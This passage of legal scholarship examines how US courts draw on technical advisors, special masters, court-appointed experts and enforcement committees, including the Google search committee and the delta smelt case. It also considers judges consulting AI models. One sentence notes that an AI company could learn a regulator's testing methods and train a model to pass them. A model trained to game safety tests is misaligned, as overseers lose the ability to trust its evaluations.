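The court also had to rely on Pettine's account of his discussions with Mead, because nobody had recorded them. Pettine had told Mead to act like a law clerk with whom he could have a "freewheeling discussion," and had promised to tell the lawyers if he wanted to use anything that went beyond their briefs. The two opinions are inconsistent about whether Mead submitted a written report. Pettine wrote that he had asked Mead for a memorandum analyzing the facts and suggesting remedies, and that Mead resigned after submitting it. On appeal the government complained that Mead had submitted no written report, and Selya answered as though that were true. The memorandum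 may never have left Pettine's chambers, in which case the appeals court ruled on whether Mead had stayed within his role without seeing the best evidence.

The next important case was *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (2000), in which the Ninth Circuit held that the trial judge had been entitled to use a technical advisor. Educators had sued California over a basic skills test for school staff, which they said discriminated against minorities. Much of the dispute was about whether the state's validation studies showed that the test measured skills the jobs required. The Ninth Circuit upheld the test.

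Judge Stephen Reinhardt, dissenting for three judges, thought the state's studies were inadequate. The trial judge himself had called one of them "unscientific." Reinhardt accepted the use of an advisor, but he suspected that the majority had reviewed the trial judge's conclusions too leniently because they looked complicated. If a trial judge relies on private advice because the subject is hard, and an appeals court defers to him for the same reason, no one may ever properly check the advice.

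A similar worry came up two years later in *Techsearch, L.L.C. v. Intel Corporation* (2002), at the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. TechSearch claimed that Intel's processors infringed its patent on a way for one computer to run instructions written for another. The trial judge, who had a technical advisor, ruled for Intel without a trial, which a judge may do only when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. The Federal Circuit examined the patent afresh and agreed with him.

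Judge Dyk, concurring in *Techsearch, L.L.C. v. Intel Corporation*, was concerned that judges might use technical advisors to settle factual disputes that ought to go to trial. A fresh review on appeal would in theory correct the mistake, but he wrote that appellate review is not always perfect and that the trial judge's view carries weight.

The majority approved the use of an advisor but set out safeguards, which Finnerty and colleagues quote. The judge should choose a neutral advisor by a "fair and open procedure" and address any allegation of bias or lack of qualifications. She should define and limit the advisor's duties, presumably in a document that the parties can read, and guard against information from outside the record. She should make explicit, "perhaps through a report or record," what the advisor taught her. This last safeguard goes further than Selya's affidavit, in which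 the advisor swears that he behaved properly but need not reveal what he said.

In 2004 the Ninth Circuit adopted almost the same list in *FTC v. Enforma*. The Federal Trade Commission had sued a company over its advertisements for weight-loss products, and the trial judge had appointed a physician and nutritionist to evaluate the science and give the court his opinions. That assignment seems closer to a witness's job than a technical advisor's, which may explain why the appeals court wanted the duties in writing.

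These safeguards are still mostly advice. Hess (2001) noted in *Judges Cooperating with Scientists* that appeals courts would overturn an appointment only for an abuse of discretion, a very forgiving standard. He thought this had done little harm while advisors were rare, but he expected programs like the AAAS's to make them more common. He proposed that appeals courts require safeguards everywhere, or that Congress enact a counterpart to Rule 706.

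Hess correctly predicted more appointments. By 2016, Finnerty and colleagues had listed advisors in patent cases in five states, many of them in eastern Texas. A New York judge had appointed an economist to assess competing economic models in an antitrust case against American Express. In Rhode Island, a chemist advised the judge on how dioxin had spread from a contaminated site. Such lists include only appointments with some public record, so they cannot show how many judges have followed the safeguards. In 2016, no rule yet governed the practice.

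### Edgar v. K.L.

An Illinois case shows how badly private contact with the judge can go wrong. Patients sued the state, claiming that its mental health system violated the Constitution. With both sides' consent, the judge appointed three experts to investigate. They could interview patients and staff without lawyers present, which made sense because people might not have spoken freely otherwise. But the experts also began to meet privately with the judge.

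The judge described the meetings as administrative and "social." Then the state's lawyers obtained a detailed agenda for a three-and-a-half-hour meeting on September 7, 1994. The agenda listed many ways the experts thought Illinois was failing its patients, and it also served as the draft outline of their final report. When the lawyers tried to find out what the experts had said, the judge blocked their subpoenas and claimed a "judicial privilege."

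In *In the Matter of James R. Edgar* (1996), the state asked the Seventh Circuit for mandamus, an order by which a higher court corrects a lower one before the case ends. Three appeals judges removed the trial judge from the case three days after the request was submitted for decision. Federal law disqualifies a judge who has personal knowledge of disputed facts. The patients' lawyers argued that what a judge learns in his own chambers isn't "personal" knowledge. The appeals judges disagreed, because a private briefing leaves no record that anyone can test. They compared such a briefing to an undercover tour of a mental hospital.

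One of the experts had written privately to the judge about releasing their report to the press and said that the fight had to be "won on the street, not just in court." The Seventh Circuit also held that the experts could no longer present themselves as the court's panel.

These experts were likely witnesses, not technical advisors, so the decision makes arrangements like Mead's riskier but does not forbid them. In Reilly the government's silence counted against it, but the parties cannot waive this ground for disqualification. A judge who learns disputed facts from a private advisor could therefore have to give up the case even if everyone had agreed to the arrangement. Pettine was also open about what he had done once the lawyers asked, while the Illinois judge refused to explain, and the appeals judges assumed the worst.

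### AI models in the judge's chambers

Judges can now ask an AI model about a technical point they don't understand, and some have used AI models in deciding cases. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" and printed the exchange in his concurring opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a dissenting judge on the District of Columbia's local appeals court asked ChatGPT whether a hot car would harm a dog, because the case depended partly on whether the danger was common knowledge.

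Other uses of AI came to light only because of mistakes. In October 2025 two federal trial judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told a Senate committee chairman that members of their staff had used AI on orders the judges later withdrew because of errors. That July, the federal courts' Administrative Office had issued interim guidance in which it warned against delegating decisions to AI and told users to verify its output. Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* lists misuse of AI tools among the hottest topics at a major meeting of judiciary leaders.

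None of these judges is known to have asked a model to explain the scientific evidence in a case, which is what a technical advisor does. Whether that would be proper probably depends on what the judge asks. A judge who asks how engineers test software for security flaws is using the model roughly as Wyzanski said he could use a book. If she uploads both sides' expert reports and asks which is more convincing, the model's role is closer to Kaysen's. She could move from the first kind of question to the second within a couple of questions without noticing.

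An AI model could meet some of the safeguards better than a person. The judge can save every instruction and answer, so the parties could read exactly what she learned from it, which nobody could do with Kaysen or Mead. A model cannot swear an affidavit, but a complete transcript is better evidence. If the judge names the model and version in advance, the parties could test it with their own questions and show her where its answers are wrong or biased toward one side. They would still find it hard to discover why, and the company that made the model might have an interest in the case.

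Keeping out information from beyond the record is much harder. A judge can tell a human advisor to explain the chemistry and ignore what he has read about the factory. A model's answers draw on a huge amount of text, which may include news reports about the dispute or one side's publicity, and its answers may also be false. The judge can turn off the model's internet access and tell it to use only the case documents, but neither step removes what it learned in training. She will also struggle to spot a fact from outside the record in a subject she doesn't understand.

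Human advisors have also been rare partly because they take effort to arrange. Pettine needed approval from the Administrative Office and from the chief judge of his circuit, under a spending limit of $1,000, and he had to telephone three economists. Asking a model takes seconds and requires nobody's cooperation. A busy judge could easily turn first to what Selya called a "near-to-last resort," and Dyk's concern would then apply to many ordinary cases.

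The Illinois decision gives judges a good reason to be open about consulting a model. The appeals judges objected above all to a briefing that nobody could reconstruct. If a judge deleted her exchange with a model, much the same objection would apply, at least if the exchange had touched on disputed facts. If she instead sent the transcript to both sides before ruling and let them respond, she would come closer to what Wyzanski eventually wished he had done, although the lawyers would have no witness to cross-examine.

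## Special masters and technical committees

A special master does part of the judge's own work, such as hearing witnesses, going through accounts or proposing findings of fact, whereas a Rule 706 expert testifies and a technical advisor explains technical matters to the judge. An ordinary special master serves in a single case, usually under Rule 53. Congress also uses the title for the officials who decide vaccine-injury claims, but they hold a standing office under their own statute.

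### How Rule 53 works

Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint a master for any duties the parties agree to. Without their agreement, the judge may appoint one to deal with matters before or after trial if no judge of the district is free to handle them effectively and in time. A master may also hold trial proceedings and recommend findings of fact, but only on issues that no jury will decide, and only if the case requires an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages, or presents "some exceptional condition."

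The judge must notify the parties and hear them before she appoints a master, and they may suggest candidates. A master may not have any connection to the case that would disqualify a judge, and must swear an affidavit about possible conflicts.

The judge then writes an order that sets out the master's duties and their limits, the deadlines, the records the master must keep and the basis for the master's pay. The order must also state when the master may talk privately with the judge or a party, the issue on which the Illinois mental health case went wrong.

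When the work is done, the master files a report and sends it to the parties, who normally have 21 days to object. The judge hears them and may take more evidence. She can adopt the report, change it, reject it or send it back with instructions. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, she must decide every objection to the master's findings of fact or conclusions of law without deferring to the master. The parties can agree to a lighter review of the findings of fact or, in some cases, to treat those findings as final.

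Whitehair (2016), in *Research on Fed. R. Civ. P. 53 from subcommittee member Greg Whitehair*, traces this fresh review of the facts to a 2003 rule change. Before then, a judge trying a case without a jury had to accept a master's findings unless they were clearly wrong. Ferleger (2004), a lawyer then serving as a special master, thought the new rule had in effect dropped the old idea that courts should avoid using masters.

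In a technical case, fresh review protects the parties less than it seems to. A judge who appointed a master because she couldn't follow the evidence must decide objections about that evidence. She will probably have a clear report and a short list of disputed points, which will be easier to work from than several thousand pages of raw material. But she still has to choose between the master and the objector on a question she found too hard. She also has little reason to look closely at findings nobody objected to.

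### Assisting a judge and replacing one

Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power of the United States to judges who hold office for life. A master has no such position, so courts have had to decide how much of a judge's work a master may do.

Judges' inherent power to appoint technical advisors comes from *Ex parte Peterson* (1920), a dispute over payment for coal. The trial judge appointed an auditor to go through the accounts, hear witnesses and report. One side objected that this would interfere with its right to a jury. The Supreme Court allowed the appointment because the auditor would only "simplify and clarify the issues" and "make tentative findings," in Justice Brandeis's words, and the jury would still decide the case.

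In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a court of appeals' writ of mandamus ordering a Chicago judge to take back two antitrust suits he had sent to a master for trial. The suits involved 93 plaintiffs and six defendants, and the lawyers had already taken more than 50 depositions. The judge, Walter La Buy, had referred the cases over the parties' objections because his calendar was crowded, the cases were complex, and he expected the trials to take weeks. The majority thought the complexity was "an impelling reason" to have an experienced judge try them.

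The court based its decision on Rule 53 and did not specify exactly what the Constitution allows. In practice, a master may gather and organize evidence and recommend answers, but a judge needs the parties' consent to let the master decide who is legally in the right.

### How often judges appoint masters

The fullest count of special masters comes from the Federal Judicial Center, where Willging, Hooper and colleagues (2000) searched the dockets of 445,729 federal cases that ended in fiscal years 1997 and 1998 for *Special Masters' Incidence and Activity*. They estimated that a judge or party had formally considered appointing a master in 2.7 cases per thousand. Judges appointed one in about 60 percent of those, or fewer than two cases in a thousand. The count includes experts appointed under Rule 706, whose expected rate was less than one appointment in 10,000 cases.

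| Type of case | Cases per 1,000 in which a master was considered |
|---|---|
| Airplane injuries | 27 |
| Environmental | 24 |
| Patent | 21 |
| Antitrust | 17 |
| All types | 2.7 |

The figures for particular types of case are rough because they come from a sample of 136 cases. The environmental rate is based on only five cases and could be anywhere from 8 to 56 per thousand. Still, masters were clearly more common in technical litigation, though even there judges seldom considered appointing one.

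The researchers looked closely at 80 cases containing 94 motions or suggestions to appoint a master. The judge had made 54 percent of the suggestions. Courts appointed a master 79 percent of the time when nobody objected and 43 percent of the time when somebody did. Money was often the obstacle. One judge said the main limit on appointing masters was "getting the money to pay for them, not the language of Rule 53." A typical master charged $200 an hour. In the 12 appointments with a known total, the median cost was about $63,000, and a quarter cost at least $315,000.

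Parties who appeared to consent sometimes had unspoken objections. One defense lawyer thought the judge had abdicated his responsibility by having a master make detailed findings on damages, but said nothing because an objection would probably have been futile. Others disliked judges' habit of appointing their own former law clerks but rarely complained on the record. Judges relied on the parties for names more than they had with Rule 706 experts. The parties had made nominations in 22 of the 39 appointments for which the files showed how the judge chose. The files recorded a search for conflicts of interest in only seven of 64 appointments.

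Judges generally accepted the masters' reports and only occasionally modified them. All the judges and nearly all the lawyers whom Willging and colleagues interviewed thought the benefits had outweighed the drawbacks. Most of them had wanted a master or at least gone along with one, so their approval is not very surprising.

About three-quarters of the masters were lawyers, and many managed exchanges of evidence or administered settlements. Such masters save the judge time but do little to close the expertise gap. When the master was a technical specialist, there could still be a gap between the master's expertise and the judge's. One such master told the researchers that the judge had asked for tutoring, but that he, the master, was "still doing all of the substantive work." He thought no judge could learn the subject in a few days or weeks. If he was right, he was in effect making much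 of a decision that formally belonged to the judge.

### Lawrence Lessig and the Microsoft case

The best-known fight over a special master in a technology case arose from a 1995 settlement in which Microsoft agreed not to make computer manufacturers take another product as a condition of getting Windows. The settlement still allowed Microsoft to develop "integrated products." In 1997, the Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking the agreement by requiring manufacturers who installed Windows 95 to also take its web browser, Internet Explorer. Microsoft replied that Windows and the browser were a single product.

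Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found the settlement too ambiguous to hold Microsoft in contempt. On December 11, 1997, he temporarily barred the practice and, without warning either side, appointed a special master, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who wrote about the internet.

Lessig's assignment covered almost the whole case. According to the Department of Justice's January 1998 brief, *In Re Microsoft Corporation*, he was to take evidence, supervise the exchange of documents, rule on contested matters, and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law by May 31. Jackson's reasons were the urgency of the case and its "complex issues of cybertechnology and contract interpretation."

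Twelve days later, Microsoft asked Judge Jackson to cancel Lessig's appointment. It argued that the case was not exceptional enough for Rule 53 and that the Constitution entitled it to a real judge. Microsoft (1997) also accused Lessig of bias, citing his writings, and complained that the parties should have been able to examine candidates before the judge chose one. According to Stanford's *Microsoft Appeals Decision to Keep Special Master*, its evidence of bias also included three emails that Lessig had sent to Netscape, its main rival in browsers. Lessig declined to step down, and Jackson kept him on. The appeals court then halted Lessig's work while it considered the matter.

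In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998), the D.C. Circuit issued a writ of mandamus that June ending Lessig's appointment. The government had compared Lessig to masters who supervise compliance with a judgment. The judges answered that nobody yet knew what the settlement required, so the parties' rights "must be determined, not merely enforced." The government also promised that Jackson would review Lessig's findings afresh, but the judges found no such promise in Jackson's order. They doubted that it would have helped, since Rule 53 then required him to accept the findings unless they were clearly wrong. They also refused to make Microsoft wait for an ordinary appeal, because going through a whole proceeding before the wrong kind of judge was itself the injury.

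The judges followed La Buy on complexity and thought the case was less technical than Jackson did. The settlement was "in plain English," and they read it to let Microsoft combine products as long as the combination offered some plausible advantage, so judges would not have to decide whether the design was good. The D.C. Circuit therefore dealt with the expertise gap much as courts reviewing agencies do, by choosing a deferential legal test that made most technical questions irrelevant. Judge Patricia Wald, who had once spent "endless hours" on designs for power-plant filters, agreed that Lessig should be removed but objected that the test was too lenient on Microsoft.

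The judges wrote in a footnote that if a case did lead a court into "deep technological mysteries," Rule 706 would be a better solution because both sides could cross-examine the expert. They called Lessig's appointment the "deputization of a vice-judge." They never ruled on the accusation of bias.

Today's Rule 53 would have required Jackson to consult the parties first and to decide any objections to Lessig's findings himself. The appointment would probably fail anyway, because the rule still requires an exceptional condition and the judges doubted that complexity could be one. This is a serious obstacle to using a master in a lawsuit against an AGI authority. The central question in such a case is whether the authority acted lawfully, and a judge could not refer it to a master over a party's objection just because the evidence was about machine learning.

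### Committees that enforce a judgment

Courts have more freedom to use masters once they have decided who is right. The D.C. Circuit accepted that judges may use masters to help carry out a remedy, even without the parties' consent. In technology cases, judges have used committees of experts for this.

The first grew out of a second, much broader antitrust case, which the government brought against Microsoft in May 1998. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) put a settlement into effect. It required Microsoft to share technical information with other software companies, and a three-member technical committee monitored its compliance. The court later extended parts of the judgment, along with the committee members' terms.

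In the Google search case, the same trial court imposed a committee after a full trial. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors and supply them with search results. He also ordered a technical committee. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he signed that December, gives the details.

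| | Microsoft committee | Google committee |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Settlement | Order after trial |
| Members | Three experts in software design and programming | Five experts in fields such as software, AI, economics and data privacy |
| Selection | Each side chose one member, and those two chose the third | The Justice Department, a group of states and Google choose one each, and a majority of those three choose the other two |
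| Past work for the company or a competitor | None in the previous year | None in the previous six months |
| Access to code | Source code | Source code and algorithms |
| Confidentiality | No public statements | No public statements, and reports stay confidential |
| Regular reports to the plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six months |
| Findings as evidence in court | Not allowed | Allowed when the plaintiffs try to enforce the judgment |

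Microsoft had as much say as the government in choosing its committee. Google picks one of five members, and the plaintiffs' two picks can outvote that person in choosing the other two. Google may object to a candidate only for lacking the required expertise or having a conflict of interest.

Both committees received access that few outsiders get. Google's committee can interview employees, copy documents, use any system that employees can use, and "study, interrogate, and interact with" the code. It can hire staff, and Google pays all its costs. It also helps decide how to protect users' privacy before Google shares their data with competitors, and recommends the security standards competitors must meet to receive it.

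The last row of the table shows the biggest change. The Microsoft committee could tell the government what it had found, but the government then had to prove any violation with other evidence. Mehta can consider the Google committee's reports as evidence, but nobody can make its members testify. Google can object to the committee's recommendations and argue against them in court, but it cannot insist on questioning the people who wrote them, as a party can with a Rule 706 expert.

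Members of the technical committee in the Google case must be free of conflicts, but they report to the plaintiffs, so the committee is not neutral in the way a Rule 706 expert is. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes such a committee as the "enforcement arm of the government," a phrase from the Microsoft litigation. Google wanted the committee to stick to technical questions, but Judge Mehta gave it wider powers to investigate, partly because Microsoft's committee had similar ones. He also gave Google a broad right to bring objections to him, after both sides promised to raise only the most important disputes, though he wrote that he was "skeptical" they would keep that promise.

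### The Google committee since January 2026

Mehta approved the first three members in January 2026 on an unopposed motion, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). They were Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd. Savage, the chair, is a former general manager at Microsoft, according to Shopifreaks' *DOJ names technical committee for Google search remedy* (2026). Abowd is a professor at Cornell. Microsoft runs the rival search engine Bing and could benefit from Google's data, but the judgment excludes only people who worked for a competitor in the previous six months. The three then chose Dirk Bergemann, a professor at Yale, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive. Mehta approved both, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

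Both sides have appealed. The plaintiffs want stronger remedies, and Google objects to the finding that it broke the law. The committee started despite the appeals because its part of the judgment took effect immediately. In March 2026, LegalTech Monitor's *Google, DOJ appeal remedies decision as US judge hires technical committee* (2026) described the committee as helping Mehta monitor Google while the D.C. Circuit considered the case. If Google wins its appeal of the finding that it broke the law, the committee will lose its legal basis.

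How well the committee has worked is hard to judge. In April, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research center, was still publishing advice on how to set it up, in *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026). The members are not allowed to speak publicly about their work, and their reports are confidential. These rules protect Google's trade secrets and its users' data, but they mean outsiders will learn about the committee's mistakes mainly when somebody takes a dispute to court.

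### Why a court could not do the same to an agency

A committee with these powers would be very useful to a judge reviewing an AGI authority, because it could rerun the authority's safety tests, question the engineers who designed them and look for errors in the code. But the judge could not appoint one in an ordinary case.

Google's committee exists because a court found that Google had broken the law and ordered it to do specific things for six years. A judge who finds an agency's decision unlawful normally cancels it or sends it back, and the agency decides again. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court warned against judges supervising the day-to-day work of agencies. The record rule is another barrier because it would normally keep out new test results and interviews with engineers.

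Public bodies sometimes come under similar supervision, usually because they have agreed to it or repeatedly broken the law. Willging and colleagues describe two employment discrimination cases in which public employers accepted detailed reforms and judges appointed lawyers to monitor them. Courts have also occasionally put monitors inside government departments. In all these cases, the monitor checks whether officials are carrying out an order, not whether their scientific judgments are correct.

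Google's committee reports to the opposing party, the government. In a lawsuit against an AGI authority, the government would be the defendant, and the opposing party could be an AI company that had been refused a license. If the committee reported to that company, the company could learn exactly how the authority tests models and train its next one to pass. The committee would therefore have to report only to the judge, who would then rely on findings that the company could not see well enough to challenge.

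The authority itself could make better use of a technical committee. If a developer broke the terms of its license, the authority could sue and ask for one with access to the developer's models and training data. The judge would then be enforcing an order against a company, as Mehta is.

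## Court-appointed experts in a case against an agency

In the breast implant litigation, the judges wanted to know whether silicone causes disease, so they welcomed any reliable new evidence. A judge reviewing an agency's decision considers only whether the agency reasoned sensibly from the administrative record. The record rule therefore excludes new tests run by an expert, or an expert's opinion that the agency got the science wrong.

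In *Florida Power & Light v. Lorion* (1985), the Supreme Court said that a judge who cannot follow the record at all should normally send the decision back to the agency for more investigation or explanation. This means she should normally ask the agency, which is the defendant, about the science before she asks anyone else.

### When a judge may look outside the record

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allows some exceptions. Judge Tang wrote the opinion in an early case, *Asarco Inc v. U S Environmental Protection Agency* (1980). EPA had ordered Asarco to install a sampling station in the 1,000-foot chimney of a copper smelter in Hayden, Arizona. The trial judge heard at least ten witnesses over four days.

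The Ninth Circuit approved of the experts who had given background on how the smelter worked. It held that the trial judge should have ignored most of the other expert testimony, because the lawyers had used it to dispute the scientific merit of EPA's order. The court said that considering new evidence "inevitably leads the reviewing court to substitute its judgment for that of the agency." But the company still won because the appeals judges struck down the order as arbitrary, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *ASARCO, Inc. v. EPA* (1980), so an agency can lose even when such testimony is excluded.

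The usual list of exceptions comes from the Ninth Circuit's *The Lands Council v. Bradley Powell* (2005), a suit by environmental groups against the Forest Service. A trial judge may admit evidence from outside the record if:

- she needs it to determine whether the agency considered all the relevant factors and explained its decision;
- the agency relied on documents that are not in the record;
- she needs it to explain technical terms or complex subject matter; or
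- the challengers have shown that the agency acted in bad faith.

Judges are supposed to read all four exceptions narrowly. A neutral expert fits most easily under the one for technical terms and complex subjects, where her role is to explain them. The exception for relevant factors lets her do a little more, because a layperson may not notice that the agency left a factor out. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho relied on this exception when sheep ranchers wanted to show that the Forest Service had ignored flaws in its own modeling.

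Explanation is hard to separate from criticism, though. An expert who explains how an agency fitted a curve to its data is interpreting the agency's work, but she has begun to assess it if she adds that most statisticians would have adjusted the data first. The delta smelt litigation in California shows how quickly this can happen.

### The smelt and the pumps

The delta smelt grows to two or three inches and lives only in the estuary between San Francisco Bay and the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers. A federal water project and a state one pump from the same estuary and supply farms and more than 20 million people. The pumps are strong enough to make two channels, the Old and Middle Rivers, flow backward. Most of the smelt that the pumps draw in die, including those that staff count at collection facilities.

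Under the Endangered Species Act, the federal Bureau of Reclamation had to ask the Fish and Wildlife Service whether the pumping would threaten the smelt's survival. The Service answers such requests in a biological opinion, and its 2005 opinion found no threat. Environmentalists sued, and in 2007 Judge Oliver Wanger, a federal trial judge in California, struck that opinion down as arbitrary. He gave the Service nine months to write a new one and later extended the deadline to a year.

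The new opinion, issued in December 2008, was more than 400 pages long and reached the opposite conclusion. The Service now called for limiting the backward flow in the two channels from December to June, to between 1,250 and 5,000 cubic feet per second depending on the season and where the fish were. Water districts and farms began suing in March 2009. California's water department took their side, and the cases went to Wanger.

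### Four experts and seven questions

The water districts and the state wanted an expert under Rule 706, but the federal agencies and the environmental groups did not (Wanger 2009, *Order re 706 Expert(s)*). This split is unsurprising. Deference protects an agency as long as the judge cannot see much wrong with its work, so another scientist reading the file is more likely to hurt the agency than help it.

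Both sides nominated candidates anyway. The water districts objected to everyone their opponents had named, arguing that years of research on the estuary had biased them. The recruiters for the breast implant panel had faced a similar problem.

Wanger appointed four experts in November 2009. Two were professors at the University of Washington: Thomas Quinn, who studied fish migration, and Andre Punt, a specialist in fish populations and statistics. The other two were appointed to explain how the water projects operated, and both worked for parties to the case. John Leahigh worked for the state water department. Paul Fujitani worked for the Bureau of Reclamation, a defendant, as the blog Infospigot's *California Water* (2010) pointed out. Wanger (2009) ordered the federal and state governments to cover Leahigh's and Fujitani's expenses.

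In February 2010, after hearing the parties' objections to a draft, Wanger sent the experts seven questions, listed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Questions for 706 Experts*. He told them to rely only on "the record," evidently to reconcile Rule 706 with the record rule. Five questions asked them to explain the evidence in the record on a particular point, such as whether cloudy water is a sign that smelt are migrating. The other two asked whether some of the Service's choices were "scientifically reasonable," which is much closer to the question Wanger had to decide himself.

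He also defined "the record" broadly, to include the pleadings and the declarations, which are written statements that the parties' own experts had prepared after the Service made its decision. He had admitted the declarations gradually. For example, he let a state engineer explain a computer model of the water projects, but the explanation was meant to show that the Service had misused the model (Wanger 2009).

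The two professors went further still and tested the Service's comparison of results from two models of how far salt water reaches inland. They asked the government for figures that would show how well the models agreed, and the files arrived in March 2010, more than a year after the Service's decision. Quinn (2010) ran what he called a "quick and rather crude" statistical test and found that the models gave very different results. Punt calculated that the gap between them was about as large as the change the Service had predicted. This work was useful, and it was also new evidence about whether the agency was right.

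### How to count the fish

The most important dispute was about a graph that plotted, for each of several years, the number of adult smelt that turned up at the pumps against the strength of the backward flow in the two channels. More fish died in years with stronger backward flow, and the increase looked much steeper beyond about 5,000 cubic feet per second.

The graph was flawed because it used raw counts. In a year when smelt are plentiful, the pumps will catch more of them at any flow. Wanger gave the example of a catch of 10,000 fish. The graph would show that catch at the same height whether the pumps had killed half of 20,000 smelt or 0.05% of 20 million.

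The usual correction is to divide each year's catch by an estimate of the population. Nobody knew how many smelt there were, but a net survey every fall gave a rough index. The Service's outside reviewers had recommended the correction, and the Service had written that it could check its result this way. It used corrected counts elsewhere in the same document but did not correct the graph.

The correction might have raised or lowered the limit. Richard Deriso, an expert for the water districts, and Ken Newman, a statistician at the Service, both redid the calculation with the correction during the lawsuit, using different statistical methods.

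| Analysis | Counts | Backward flow at which catches start to climb (cubic feet per second) |
|---|---|---|
| The Service, reading the graph by eye | Raw | About 5,000 |
| The Service, fitting two straight lines | Raw | 1,162 |
| Newman | Corrected | 4,000 |
| Deriso | Corrected | 6,100 |

Wanger noted that the difference between Newman's figure and Deriso's represented a very substantial amount of water every year.

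Punt told the judge that the Service had been unreasonable if it relied only on the raw counts, since it had the data to correct them. He added that raw counts would be justified if losing any smelt, however small a share of the population, did lasting harm. Quinn thought it was reasonable to rely partly on the graph. He worried that corrected counts could hide a danger, because the pumps seemed to take a larger share of the smelt when smelt were scarce. Nearly all smelt die after a year, so a couple of bad years could wipe out the species.

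Quinn also doubted that catches jumped at 5,000 or any other number, though he admitted that his reasons were "more intuitive than statistical." He asked why the limit should be 5,000 and not 4,900. The Service had to draw a line somewhere, and he thought it deserved some leeway. The same is true of almost any numerical limit, including a pass mark on an AI safety test. But he concluded that, on balance, the incomplete analysis had undermined the case for these particular limits.

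### Wanger's ruling

Wanger (2010), in *San Luis & Delta-Mendota Water Authority et al v. Salazar et al*, accepted that the pumping probably put the smelt in jeopardy, but he held that the flow limits were arbitrary and sent the opinion back to the Service. He called the use of raw counts "scientifically unacceptable" and cited the two professors and the parties' experts, including Newman, who had agreed that the Service should scale the counts to the population.

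Wanger stated this more strongly than Punt and Quinn had. Both had said that the Service could use the graph together with other evidence, so it mattered whether the Service had any. The government's lawyers pointed to several studies, but Wanger found that the Service had never explained how any of them led to a limit of 5,000.

On another point, Wanger thought the science was poor but still ruled for the Service. Fisheries biologists normally build a model of a population's whole life cycle and use it to test how much each threat matters. Punt found it surprising that the Service had not built one for the smelt, and Wanger called the failure "inexplicable." But the law requires an agency to use the best science *available*, and no suitable model existed in 2008, so Wanger concluded he had no power to order one.

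In 2010 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Service's work and found the restrictions scientifically justified. Wanger refused to consider this review, which was outside the record, because it came after the Service's decision. But he relied extensively on the parties' declarations, which were also outside the record and written after the decision.

### The appeal

The declarations became the main procedural issue on appeal. Courthouse News' *Power of Experts in Smelt Case Faces Scrutiny* reports that a lawyer for the environmental groups told the Ninth Circuit the Service's opponents had filed 61. "It's almost like a mini-trial," said Judge Johnnie Rawlinson. She distinguished between a judge who calls an expert to explain a complicated theory and one who compares rival affidavits to decide which theory is better.

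The Ninth Circuit made that distinction part of its holding in *San Luis v. Jewell* (2014). Judge Jay Bybee, writing for the majority, called the Service's opinion "a big bit of a mess" and partly blamed Wanger's deadline. He was "sympathetic to the district court's need for a scientific interpreter" and saw no reasonable objection to the four appointed experts, and no party had raised one on appeal. The majority therefore kept the four experts' testimony and disregarded the parties' extra declarations, which it thought had turned the case into a debate over whether the Service was right.

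This helps a judge who wants neutral advice, but it is a fairly weak precedent. Since no one objected, the majority never had to decide whether the experts' answers stayed within the exceptions. It also didn't discuss whether a court-appointed expert may call an agency's choice unreasonable or analyze data the agency never saw, and a future agency could well object to both.

The majority then upheld the flow limits. It acknowledged that the Service could have done more and that both professors thought the analysis fell short, but held that an agency facing so much uncertainty may choose the more cautious method. Raw counts measure how many fish the pumps kill, while corrected counts measure the share of the population killed, and the majority thought that choosing between them was partly a matter of policy. In 2000, for example, the pumps caught an extraordinary number of smelt, but smelt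 were so abundant that the corrected figure was below average.

It is less clear that the Service made this choice deliberately, and the Chenery doctrine bars judges from supplying a reason for it. The majority found the reason in a statement that the smelt could no longer tolerate even "moderate" losses, but that statement appears about sixty pages before the graph and does not mention the choice between raw and corrected counts.

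The majority also found more support for the limit than Wanger had. It read a chart based on one study's estimates of the share of smelt lost at different flows as showing that losses usually passed 10 percent beyond 5,000 cubic feet per second. A computer simulation of drifting larvae predicted heavy losses near that level. The state's water department had recommended a limit of 5,000 before it joined the lawsuit against the Service. The Service also did use corrected counts to set a yearly cap on the number of smelt the pumps could take, and that cap influenced the flows it allowed from day to day.

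Part of the support for the number came from Wanger. In 2007, while the Service was rewriting its first opinion, he imposed a temporary limit of 5,000, which "was established by Wanger" according to the notes of one of the Service's meetings. He based the limit on two studies that used raw counts, and the majority thought it was hard to blame the Service for taking them seriously.

The appeals judges seem to have misread one technical passage. The Service had written that the apparent jump at 5,000 was probably not real. It then found a change in the trend at 1,162 and ran further checks on that result. The majority described these checks as though they had confirmed the jump at 5,000. Punt's memorandum, which the majority had agreed to consider, reported no statistical evidence of a jump there. The mistake may not have affected the outcome, given the other support for the limit, but it shows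 that the judges who make the final decision can miss a neutral expert's clear answer.

### The dissents and the salmon case

Judge Morris Arnold, dissenting in part, would have let Wanger consider some of the declarations and agreed with him about the raw counts. He saw no dispute between experts on that issue, because the Service's own statistician had broadly accepted the criticism. He also thought that on highly technical matters a judge often has to look outside the record to learn which factors the agency should have considered, since otherwise she has to take the agency's word for it. Rawlinson disagreed only with the majority's separate holding that the Bureau of Reclamation had to prepare an environmental impact statement before it adopted the limits.

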